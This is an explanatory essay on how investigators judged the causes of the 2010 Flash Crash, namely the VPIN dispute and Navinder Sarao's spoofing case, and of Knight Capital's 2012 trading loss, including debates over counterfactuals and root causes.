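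Their measure is the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN). It divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume instead of equal time, and calculates how one-sided each one is:

$$\text{VPIN} = \frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{n} \left|V_\tau^S - V_\tau^B\right|}{nV}$$

*V* is the size of a bucket, *n* is the number of recent buckets, and *V^S* and *V^B* are the volumes in bucket *τ* that sellers and buyers initiated. If sellers initiated 600, 800 and 450 contracts in three buckets of 1,000, the differences between selling and buying are 200, 600 and 100, so VPIN is 900/3,000, or 0.3. VPIN is 0 if every bucket is balanced and 1 if every bucket is entirely one-sided.

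In 2011 the three reported that VPIN was unusually high in the hours before the crash, and that it was linked to how much prices moved soon after it was measured. López de Prado told reporters that the measure could have given two hours' warning and would be much more effective than a circuit breaker, according to press quotations in Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*.

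Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed nearly all of this in *VPIN and the flash crash* (2014). They found that VPIN predicted short-run volatility poorly and reached its all-time high only after the crash. They argued that its predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity.

That link comes from how the method decides who initiated a trade. One version takes all the volume in, say, one minute and divides it between buying and selling according to how far the price moved, without looking at individual trades. If the price did not move, half the volume counts as buying. If it rose by one standard deviation, 84% does. Suppose that a bucket normally takes ten minutes to fill, and that price changes are random and follow a bell curve. The ups and downs within each bucket largely cancel out, and VPIN averages about 0.15. If trading becomes ten times as heavy,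 a single minute fills a bucket, nothing cancels out, and VPIN averages 0.5, even though nobody is better informed and the trading is no more one-sided than before.

E-mini volume was about ten times its usual level around the time of the crash. VPIN averages over many past buckets, so such a jump would show up in it with a delay, which fits with VPIN peaking after the crash.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in the same journal with *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They wrote that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions the three had not drawn, rather than replicating their results. They added that independent research, and even some of the critics' own results, supported their position.

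Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *Reflecting on the VPIN dispute*, then proposed a test that depends less on the details of the method. They checked whether VPIN helped to predict volatility once current volume and volatility were known, and found no evidence that it did. This is the more telling criticism, because anyone can observe volume and volatility without VPIN, so a warning signal is useful only if it adds information to them. Andersen and Bondarenko also reported that labelling every trade correctly, instead of guessing from price changes, reversed the original results.

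Even a reliable warning would not have identified the cause, because high readings at noon could have come from informed sellers driving market makers away or from widespread selling on the news from Greece.

### One afternoon and no repeat

Testing most of the disputed claims would require replaying the market of 6 May 2010 with one thing changed, which investigators cannot do. They can sometimes replay an AI agent's run this way.

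| Question | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Did the sale set off the fall? | The same afternoon without the sale |
| Did HFTs trade differently from usual? | HFTs on 6 May and on earlier days |
| Did HFTs make the fall deeper? | The same afternoon with HFTs absent or selling more slowly |
| Did failing arbitrage leave the seller short of buyers? | The same sale with arbitrage working |
| Could anyone have seen it coming? | Readings before the crash and on many days without one |

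Records can supply the comparison only for the questions about HFTs' usual behaviour and about warning signs. The other three questions are about what would have happened that afternoon under different conditions. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. For example, people took the claim that HFTs did not change their behaviour to mean that HFTs did not matter.

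A simulation can substitute for repeating the event. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used a model of simulated traders and found that indicators built from detailed trading data could signal a likely flash crash about a minute ahead. With a model like this, researchers can remove one seller and run the afternoon again. But the result depends on the rules they give the other simulated traders, and much of the dispute is about how the real traders would have reacted.

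Researchers can also study many smaller events instead of one big one. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied sudden price moves in 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years. They used Nanex's definition, which requires the price to move by more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though more than a quarter of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day.

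Henrichs and colleagues found that larger price jumps tended to follow lighter trading, and that the spread had usually begun to widen before the jump. If large sales were the main cause, the largest jumps should have followed the heaviest trading. They think that cancelled orders probably left gaps in the order book, so a market order then moved the price sharply. On this view, it doesn't matter whether that order came from an HFT, another algorithm or a person.

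This supports the idea that a thin order book was a major factor on 6 May, but only by analogy. The events lasted a second or two, whereas the E-mini fell for several minutes under sustained selling. The researchers also lacked full order-book data, so they had to infer the cancellations.

### Two accounts that were not independent

The official report and the study by Kirilenko and his co-authors both describe a large sale of E-mini contracts overwhelming intermediaries who could hold only a few thousand. According to the study's 2017 version, the official narrative was based in part on the study's first draft, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the CFTC's chairman and commissioners received a briefing on the results before the official report came out.

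The 2017 article in turn relies on the official report. It opens with a long quotation from the report and takes from it that the large sale was the triggering event. It then studies how intermediaries behaved under that selling pressure, but does not test whether the sale was the trigger, so it cannot count as further evidence that it was. Menkveld and Yueshen's work on the seller's own trades is a better check, and it emphasises a different factor.

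Outsiders could not easily run more checks because the account-level data was confidential. The 2014 version acknowledges that other researchers were unlikely ever to validate its results independently, and that its authors deliberately obscured some of what they published to protect traders' identities.

### The fight over researchers' access

In December 2012 CME Group complained to the CFTC about its use of outside researchers. GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program* attributed this to a letter that Reuters obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The law that stops the CFTC from revealing traders' positions also protects their trade secrets, and CME Group alleged that published research might let outsiders work out high-frequency firms' strategies, according to *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* (2013) by the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a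 group of independent experts on financial regulation.

The worry had some basis. The Flash Crash study put only 16 accounts in its HFT group, and an average over so few accounts reveals far more about each one than an average over thousands of small traders. But CME Group also had a lot to lose from research into its most active customers.

The CFTC looked into the complaint for two days, then shut down the research programme and banned its economists from publishing or presenting any papers. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, asked the agency's Office of the Inspector General to investigate, and the office published its findings in its *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014). It found that the law allowed the CFTC to use confidential data for research. Witnesses knew of no case of anyone misusing the data, but the agency had controlled its use and removal so poorly that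 nobody could be certain.

Missing records were a problem here too. With a log of who had opened which files, the CFTC might have cleared its researchers, or caught the guilty ones, within weeks. Instead it reviewed every paper, and by October 2013 it had released three of the 24 that were waiting. Some reviews took more than eight months, even for papers that contained no confidential data. The CFTC cleared the Flash Crash study on 21 February 2014. According to Themis Trading, a broker that campaigns against HFTs, the programme had 39 economists before the shutdown and 11 in January 2014.

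Kirilenko and colleagues had argued that HFTs, by routinely taking the last good offers, made it more expensive for slower market makers to stay in the market, and so could make crashes more likely. They wanted to measure that cost directly, which would have helped to show how much HFTs contributed to the crash on 6 May. In 2014 they wrote that they could not do this because the CFTC had cut off academics' access to the data.

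The inspector general recommended restarting the programme with similar research capabilities, stricter control of the data and faster reviews. In a follow-up, the CFTC Office of the Inspector General (2016) found some progress, but also found that the economists' office had restricted research that might be controversial.

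## Judging one participant's share: the Sarao prosecution

In April 2015, nearly five years after the Flash Crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' London house. US authorities accused him of spoofing (placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders) and said this had contributed to the crash. The official 2010 report had not named him. According to Fortune (2015), US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a role. Sarao later admitted to spoofing, but people still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

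### How the layered orders worked

Traders can see how many E-minis other people are offering or bidding for at the ten best prices on each side of the order book. Many traders and programs compare the two totals, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), and expect the price to fall if sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders. Sarao had a program built that made sell orders look more plentiful than they were. On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, one round went like this:

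1. Just after noon, the lowest-priced sell order was at 1,172.50. The program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00.
2. Whenever the market price changed, the program moved all four orders with it, so that they stayed at least three ticks (0.75 points) above the lowest-priced sell order.
3. After 12 minutes and 152 changes to each order, Sarao cancelled all four. Nobody had bought a single contract from them.

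To reach even the nearest of these orders, a buyer had to buy everything on offer at three lower prices before the program moved the order away, usually in less than half a second. Sarao also placed orders that he did want to fill. While the program was on, he typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. After switching it off, he typically bought contracts and sold them as the price recovered.

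### His orders on 6 May

The program was usually active for about seven minutes at a time, but on 6 May Sarao left it on for more than two hours without a break.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:17 | Sarao's program places five sell orders, 3,000 contracts in all |
| 1:33 | He begins adding sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts by hand |
| 2:13 | The program's total rises to 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million |
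| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:40:12 | Sarao switches the program off, which cancels its orders |
| 2:41 | The E-mini's steep fall begins |
| 2:45 | His orders by hand end, after 135 in all, of which he cancelled 132 |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low, and the exchange pauses trading |

The program's orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book during those two hours. When Sarao cancelled them, they nearly equaled the whole buy side, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015). But the complaint counts only orders at the ten visible prices as the "order book". The official 2010 report put all waiting buy orders at $2.65 billion at 2:30, or roughly 48,000 contracts, and 3,600 contracts is less than 8% of that. The visible book is the right comparison for judging whether he misled other traders, because it was all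 they could see. The full book is more useful for estimating how large a sale the market could absorb.

The government's figures also allow a rough estimate of the visible book without Sarao's orders. If his 3,600 contracts equalled the buy side and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side, sellers were offering about 12,000 to 18,000 contracts, or three and a half to five times what buyers wanted. Without his orders, sellers would still have been offering two and a half to four times what buyers wanted. He made the imbalance worse, but most of it came from other people.

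The timing is a problem for the government's case. The program had been off for almost a minute when the steep fall began, and neither complaint mentions any more layered orders before the low. According to the CFTC, the price typically recovered when Sarao switched the program off. He may have been placing orders by hand during the fall, but at his average rate he would have placed only about nine in the last five minutes, and he typically cancelled such orders within two seconds.

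### What the courts decided

The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) alleged that Sarao's conduct "contributed to the market conditions that led to" the crash, but the authorities never said that he caused it on his own. The agency's expert, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, concluded that the program contributed to imbalances and conditions that "the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration" before the crash. The lawyer Steven Lofchie, in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, objected that Hendershott was only repeating the regulators' view that these conditions led to the deterioration. He added that everyone in a market "contributes" to one side of the order book or the other.

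In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, covering his scheme from 2009 to 2014, and one count of spoofing on 10 March 2014. The specific ban on spoofing took effect in July 2011, so it did not apply to his orders on 6 May 2010, but laws against fraud and manipulation did. The statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes his layered orders on 6 May but does not mention the crash. Prosecutors agreed to drop the other 20 counts, ten of them for price manipulation.

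Days later Sarao settled with the CFTC and agreed to pay about $38.6 million. In the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he admitted all the agency's allegations, including that he had contributed to "an extreme order book imbalance" on 6 May. The admission is legally binding, but it is poor evidence about the crash because Sarao, though he knew his own intentions, could not know what thousands of other traders would have done without his orders.

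Causation could have greatly affected Sarao's sentence. US guidelines base the recommended sentence for fraud partly on the losses an offender could reasonably have foreseen, and the market had briefly lost about $1 trillion in value on 6 May. But the plea agreement used Sarao's own gain of $12.9 million instead of anyone's losses, so nobody had to work out how much of the fall he had caused.

In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Sarao to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to prison, citing his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and his help with other cases. She told him that his actions "contributed to abusing the integrity of the market", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Her statement is a judgment about his conduct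 and does not establish how far prices would have fallen without him.

Courts could convict and punish Sarao without settling that question because the claims against him need different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| He spoofed | Proof that he meant to cancel the orders when he placed them |
| He manipulated the price | Proof that he meant to move the price and did, even by one tick |
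| He contributed to the imbalance | A count of his orders and everyone else's |
| He helped to cause the crash | A sound estimate of what other traders would have done that afternoon without his orders |

The evidence for spoofing was very strong. In 2009 Sarao told a programmer by email that he wanted to "spoof [the market] down", and later the same month he complained of "getting hit on my spoofs all the time". Emails like these prove what he intended, but they have no bearing on the last row of the table.

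### Testing his effect on prices

Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined causation in a 2016 draft, also titled *The Flash Crash*. They bought the exchange's record of the E-mini's order book, which gives the total orders at each of the ten visible prices on both sides, with every change timestamped to the millisecond. The record doesn't identify traders, so they could not pick out Sarao's orders, but they could see where in the book the imbalance was. In the hour before the crash, buy and sell orders were fairly balanced at the prices closest to the market, while sell orders were unusually heavy further away, which fits his method. Several days in late April and early May had a similar imbalance but no crash.

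They then measured whether such an imbalance predicts a fall. For 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they related the E-mini's price change over five seconds to the imbalance just before:

$$r_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *r* is the percentage change in price, *d* is the number of contracts on offer minus the number buyers want at the chosen price levels, and *ε* is again the unexplained part. The coefficient *β*₁ measures how much the price tends to move after a given imbalance.

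An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the fourth to seventh price levels, Sarao's usual pattern, was associated with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. That is less than a hundredth of the E-mini's smallest possible price move. The fall on 6 May was about 500 basis points. When 6 May was excluded from the sample, the estimate was even smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

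Sarao's orders were in the book for 143 minutes. On the generous assumption that the effect built up afresh every five seconds and grew in proportion to his orders, it would have lowered the price by about 0.3% in total. The E-mini fell 3.6% over those 143 minutes and about 5% more in the crash itself.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and that the official account of a nervous market and one large sale was enough to explain it. They supported this with a simulated market in which fast traders sell whenever the price has just dropped by two ticks. When other traders accounted for 60% of the activity, 45 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and extra selling like Waddell & Reed's raised this to 54. Because the simulated market often crashed with neither a spoofer nor Waddell & Reed's selling, it supports the official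 account less strongly than it may seem to.

The three researchers found another possible cause in the data. From 2:42:45, some off-exchange trades in the ETF SPY appeared late on the public feed, with nothing to mark them as old. The delay grew, and the firms reporting these trades started to label them as out of sequence only when it reached 90 seconds, the most that the rules allowed. The researchers could not tell whether the late reports helped cause the crash by making trading programs stop buying, or were just a result of the rush of trading.

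### The government's best reply

The government could answer that an average over 34 mostly ordinary days is weak evidence about a market that is running out of buyers. In the equation, each extra sell order has the same small effect, however thin the book is. On 6 May, Sarao's sell orders for 3,600 contracts nearly matched the visible buy side and may have been enough to make some programs stop buying. Buyers who had left over the previous two hours also had no reason to return within a minute of his cancelling the orders. Aldrich and his co-authors accept that nobody can rule out such a mechanism after the fact.

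This also answers one of Lofchie's objections, that Sarao traded on more than 800 days and the market crashed on only one. As with the HFTs, the same behaviour can do more harm when the order book is thin.

There is some evidence that the program moved prices at least a little. According to the consent order, Sarao's genuine trades earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract while the program was active as when he had no spoof orders in the market. The price also fell by more than one tick, on average, while the program was on. But Sarao chose when to switch it on, and he told a British regulator that he used such orders when he thought the market "excessively weak or strong". If he tended to start the program when he expected a fall, prices would have dropped and his trades would have done better even if nobody had reacted to his orders.

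The size of the effect is a bigger problem for the government. The E-mini fell about 57 points, or 228 ticks, between 2:40 and its low. Finance professor Craig Pirrong made a similar criticism of Hendershott's estimates and likened the choice of sample days to "cherry picking", according to FindKnowDo's *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"*. The reply makes it plausible that Sarao contributed to the crash, but the government never published an estimate of how much less the E-mini would have fallen without him.

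Even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's orders, he would not necessarily be responsible for all of it. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result, since he had used the same methods on many other days and nothing remotely similar had happened. They also worry that regulators who blame a spoofer might prosecute more spoofers and neglect the market weaknesses that the 2010 report described.

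### Why the first investigation could miss him

The layered orders barely appear in trade records. Sarao's program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, but only 81 contracts from them traded. His genuine trades do appear there, and came to 62,077 contracts during the long run that ended at 2:40. But he normally bought as many contracts as he sold over a day, so in the trade data he would have looked like one more fast intermediary. He could easily be missing from a list of the largest net sellers, which is where the CFTC's staff looked first.

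Ranking traders by the volume of orders they modified would instead have put Sarao at the top. Over the whole day he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts, counting each change separately, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million. The exchange's order records included a code for the trader behind each order, and the CFTC's staff had said in May 2010 that they were studying cancellations. The evidence was therefore available, but it is unclear whether the staff overlooked his orders or saw them and thought them unimportant.

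The exchange had noticed Sarao even earlier, in March 2010, when it alerted his broker to 1,613 error messages in five minutes about orders that were no longer in the book. The broker found that he seemed to be deleting "a huge amount of orders a second". Sarao apologised and claimed he had only been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did all day. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, the exchange reminded him that it expected traders to act in good faith when entering orders before the market opened.

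A whistle-blower eventually exposed Sarao, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. After his plea, Sarao took investigators through videos he had made of his own trading and showed them how to spot cheating in an order book. The government then reprogrammed its software for detecting manipulation.

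## Tracing a failure inside one firm: Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's failure was easier to explain than the Flash Crash two years earlier, because the faulty code, the warnings and the staff's response were all inside one company. Nobody could separate Sarao's effect on the Flash Crash from that of thousands of other traders. Most of what is public about Knight's failure comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case and traces the failure to a programming change made in 2005. Engineers have disputed how much the order explains, and popular accounts have added details that it doesn't contain.

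### How 212 customer orders became 4 million trades

Knight's router, called SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. It once had a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to add up the shares bought and stopped when the parent order was filled. For example, if a customer wanted 500 shares, Power Peg might send child orders for 100 at a time until the counter reached 500.

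Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop buying once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps, to use it in another application, and Power Peg lost its ability to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, and nobody noticed the fault because the code was not in use. If activated to fill an order for 500 shares, it would have kept buying 100 shares at a time after reaching 500.

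In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, which would offer small investors slightly better prices. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part, and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

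SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few each day, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders for the new programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

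Flagged orders triggered the failure when they reached the eighth server. The old code, the disconnected counter, the reused flag and the missed server were contributing factors, and the oldest had been there for nine years.

### The speed of the trading and the size of the loss

The SEC gives totals for about 45 minutes of trading, which work out to these average rates:

| Total | Average rate |
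|---|---|
| 4 million trades | 1,480 a second |
| 397 million shares | 147,000 a second |
| $6.65 billion in unwanted positions | $2.5 million a second |
| $460 million lost | $10.2 million a minute |

Each of the 212 customer orders led, on average, to about 19,000 trades totaling about 1.9 million shares. At two seconds per trade, a person would have needed more than 45 minutes to read the trades made in the first second.

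The loss per minute is less meaningful than the other figures because Knight did not know its loss when the orders stopped. By then it had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its own orders had moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight then had to sell the shares it had bought, after its own buying had pushed their prices up. It seems to have lost the money in these sales, as Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. It would likewise have lost money buying back the shares it had sold short, because its selling would have pushed their prices down.

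Knight had closed all the positions by the next day and put its loss at about $440 million, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012). Accounts of the failure still give either $440 million or $460 million. In its third-quarter results, Knight reported $457.6 million in trading losses, or $461.1 million including related costs. The $3.5 million difference matches what it reported spending on professional fees, so the SEC's figure of "over $460 million" probably includes some fees, although the SEC's order attributes all of it to the unwanted positions.

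### Unread warnings and a repair that spread the fault

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when orders that some customers had sent for pre-market trading caused one of Knight's systems to start e-mailing a group of staff. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

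Someone who read them might still have missed the problem. The wording suggests that an old function was safely switched off, and few people at Knight may have remembered what Power Peg was. The reader would have had to work out that a server still had the old code, because the new code should have removed Power Peg.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit did not stop any orders. If most of the unwanted trades went into the account, its position would have passed the limit within about a second at the average rate and ended up more than 3,000 times as large as the limit. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place and did not send alerts. It also did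 not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Under heavy trading, including that morning, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing position was coming from.

Knight had a control that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It did not apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 customer orders.

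The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This put Power Peg back on those servers, though it would have been a sensible repair if the new code had been faulty. If Knight's systems spread orders evenly, the share of new flagged orders that reached the faulty code rose from one in eight to all. The SEC did not publish the time of this step, how much of the loss came after it, or how staff finally stopped the orders.

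Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whether the fault was in the old code or the new. It would also have interrupted a system that normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. Knight had no procedure setting out when its staff should accept that interruption.

### A $7.5 million loss ten months earlier

Knight had lost money through erroneous orders before. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, using made-up data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data and offered to buy and sell shares at prices based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, compared with earnings of $26.9 million for the entire previous quarter.

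Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. All three changes addressed the problem that had just occurred and would not have affected SMARS, which failed during market hours for a different reason.

The second change could have been useful elsewhere. It made a system stop and wait after a trade instead of continuing as if nothing were wrong. SMARS needed something similar, such as a rule to stop once it had bought more shares than the customer had ordered. According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether its other systems needed protection against erroneous orders.

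Knight's formal reviews had the same weakness. Its 2011 assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. A review like that can find a broken control but not a missing one. Finding the gap required asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, and the reviews did not consider this.

### What could have averted or limited the loss

The SEC named six missing safeguards that could have made a difference. Each one implies a counterfactual.

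| Missing safeguard | What it could have done | What its success depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Retest of Power Peg in 2005 | Shown that the counter no longer worked for it | Someone repairing or deleting code that nobody used |
| Second technician's check of the installation | Found the server without the new code | The second technician looking at every server |
| Use of the e-mails in system monitoring | Warned staff before the market opened | Someone understanding the message within 89 minutes |
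| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Caught the excess orders early | An automatic stop, or a fast human response |
| Firm-wide capital limit linked to order entry | Cut off orders once positions grew too large | A limit low enough to matter |
| Rule for disconnecting a faulty system | Shortened the 45 minutes | Staff recognising that the rule applied |

The retest, the second check and the e-mails could have prevented the failure. The other three could only have limited it, but they would also have helped with faults that nobody had foreseen. For example, a second check of the installation would not have caught a fault in the new code itself, but comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have.

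This makes it hard to single out one root cause. Removing any one of the unused code, the disconnected counter, the reused flag or the missed server would have prevented the loss. The list of safeguards does not cover the flag. If Knight had created a new one, the eighth server would probably have mishandled some orders but would not have started Power Peg. A commenter on one popular account of the failure drew that lesson and advised programmers never to reuse a variable.

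People choose a "root cause" partly based on what they want to fix or whom they hold responsible. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, called the lack of a retest of the old code in 2005 the biggest failure, and the lack of a second check of the servers in 2012 perhaps the least serious. A manager who wanted to prevent a similar loss next month might reverse that ranking, because checking eight servers is much quicker than retesting years of old code.

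The case for the capital limit is the strongest of the six, because an automatic limit does not need anyone to read an e-mail, understand it or make a decision. If Knight had set the limit at $500 million of unwanted positions, 250 times the limit on the account, SMARS would have reached it in about three and a half minutes at the average rate. If Knight had then lost 7% of its position, as it actually did, the loss would have been roughly $35 million.

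The loss could have been much smaller still, since Knight's own orders moved the prices. Suppose that buying *Q* shares raises the price steadily by a total of *kQ*, and that the price later returns to where it started. Knight pays on average *kQ*/2 too much for each share, so

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{kQ^2}{2}$$

Half the position would then mean a quarter of the loss. With about 7.5% of the actual position, Knight would have lost about 0.6% of $460 million, or roughly $3 million. Both estimates leave out Knight's other business and changes in the pace of trading, but even the higher one is less than a tenth of the actual loss.

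At least one check had to come after SMARS had divided up the orders. The 212 orders were valid when they reached SMARS, which then turned them into millions that nobody wanted, so no earlier check could have detected the problem. Varma doubted that a router needs its own checks, since a program that has verified a customer's password does not ask for it again at every later step. That works when the earlier check covers everything that could go wrong, which was not the case at Knight.

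### Allspaw's objection to the order

Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. The SEC wrote its order to show that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), John Allspaw, who ran infrastructure and operations at the online marketplace Etsy, warned other engineers against treating the SEC order as an explanation of the accident. He argued that it shows where Knight's practice differed from the rules but not why its staff acted as they did.

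He objected above all to the counterfactuals, such as "They should have checked the eighth server," because they describe something that did not happen. To explain the failure, an investigator has to find out why the technician believed the job was finished. People generally do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see, so an action that looks foolish afterwards usually had a reason at the time. If the technician had relied on a misleading display, for instance, a second technician might have reached the same conclusion from it.

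Allspaw also described two biases that affect such reviews. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was, because the reviewer already knows which signals mattered. The 97 e-mails look like an obvious warning now, so he asked whether staff had received such messages before and had reason to trust them. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals* (2019) uses unread e-mail alerts as a standard example of this kind of reasoning. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it. Allspaw asked whether readers would think Knight equally careless if it had lost only $1,000.

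The size of a firm's loss is a poor measure of how careful it was, because the loss depends partly on what the exchanges decide afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 securities on 1 August but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade News, so Knight bore the cost of most of its trades. In a later, roughly comparable case, Goldman Sachs accidentally sent orders that led to trades in about 1.5 million options contracts within minutes of the opening. The options exchanges cancelled or repriced many of those trades, according to the SEC, which charged the bank under the same rule as Knight.

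A firm can also be criticized either for continuing to trade or for stopping. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight, which people blamed for continuing, with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. He and three colleagues wrote to the *New York Times* to praise the halt. The newspaper did not print their letter and instead ran a piece that, in his summary, called the halt unnecessary. Had the exchange stayed open and lost control, critics would presumably have said it should have stopped. A rule agreed in advance, such as disconnecting any system whose positions exceed a set amount, would help because reviewers could check whether staff had followed it.

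Allspaw listed questions that the order doesn't answer, such as why removing the new code seemed like a promising fix and whether the team had seen similar symptoms before. Only the people involved could answer most of these. He noted that the order includes neither their accounts nor any description of what they did well.

Richard Cook, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, replied in a comment on the same article that Allspaw had not gone far enough. Cook wrote that knowing the outcome biases people even after they are warned about the bias, so no review can be fully objective. Reviewers also tend to name only the causes they think they can change; air accident reports, for example, do not list gravity as a cause.

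### The case for the regulator's approach

The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the failure. This weakens Allspaw's suggestion that the SEC in effect defined "appropriate" controls by the outcome, so that Knight's would have counted as appropriate the day before the failure. The rule already required firms to have controls that would block orders above a preset capital limit, and Knight had no such control for the firm as a whole. Another commenter on Allspaw's article made this point and argued that the SEC had prescribed the right controls years in advance. Allspaw replied that words such as "appropriate" left a lot open. They do leave open how high a limit should be, but Knight's main problem was that no firm-wide capital limit would block its orders.

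Knight's own practice also supports the SEC. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits. Knight already used these safeguards, so it did not need hindsight to think of them. The order does not explain why Knight used them in some places but not around SMARS, which an investigator would still want to know.

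Hindsight is a bigger concern with the second technician. The rule does not mention installation checks, and the SEC inferred the need for them from a general duty to have reasonably designed controls. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had published no formal guidance on the rule at the time, and that some of the findings, including those about installing code, resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed only in March 2013. Varma similarly objected that the two failures he considered most serious dated from 2003 and 2005, before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010. He suspected that the SEC had added weaker charges because a $12 million fine over one missed server would have been awkward to impose.

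Investigators cannot avoid counterfactuals altogether, although Allspaw was right that "they should have noticed" does not explain why people didn't. His own definition of a post-mortem includes recommendations to prevent similar events, and every recommendation assumes that a certain change would have led to a different outcome. Some counterfactuals also explain what happened. "With a working counter, Power Peg would have stopped" identifies the part of the system that failed. Knight could have tested that claim by running the old code on an isolated server with and without the counter, much as a developer can sometimes replay an AI agent's run. A claim about what a second technician would have noticed is much harder to test.

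Experimental evidence supports the worry that counterfactuals lead to poor remedies. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim found that after people had come up with an "if only" thought about an accident, many chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a field where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. The SEC mostly avoided this focus on human error. It did not name the technician, and it required Knight to pay for an independent consultant to review its software development, routers, capital limits and incident response.

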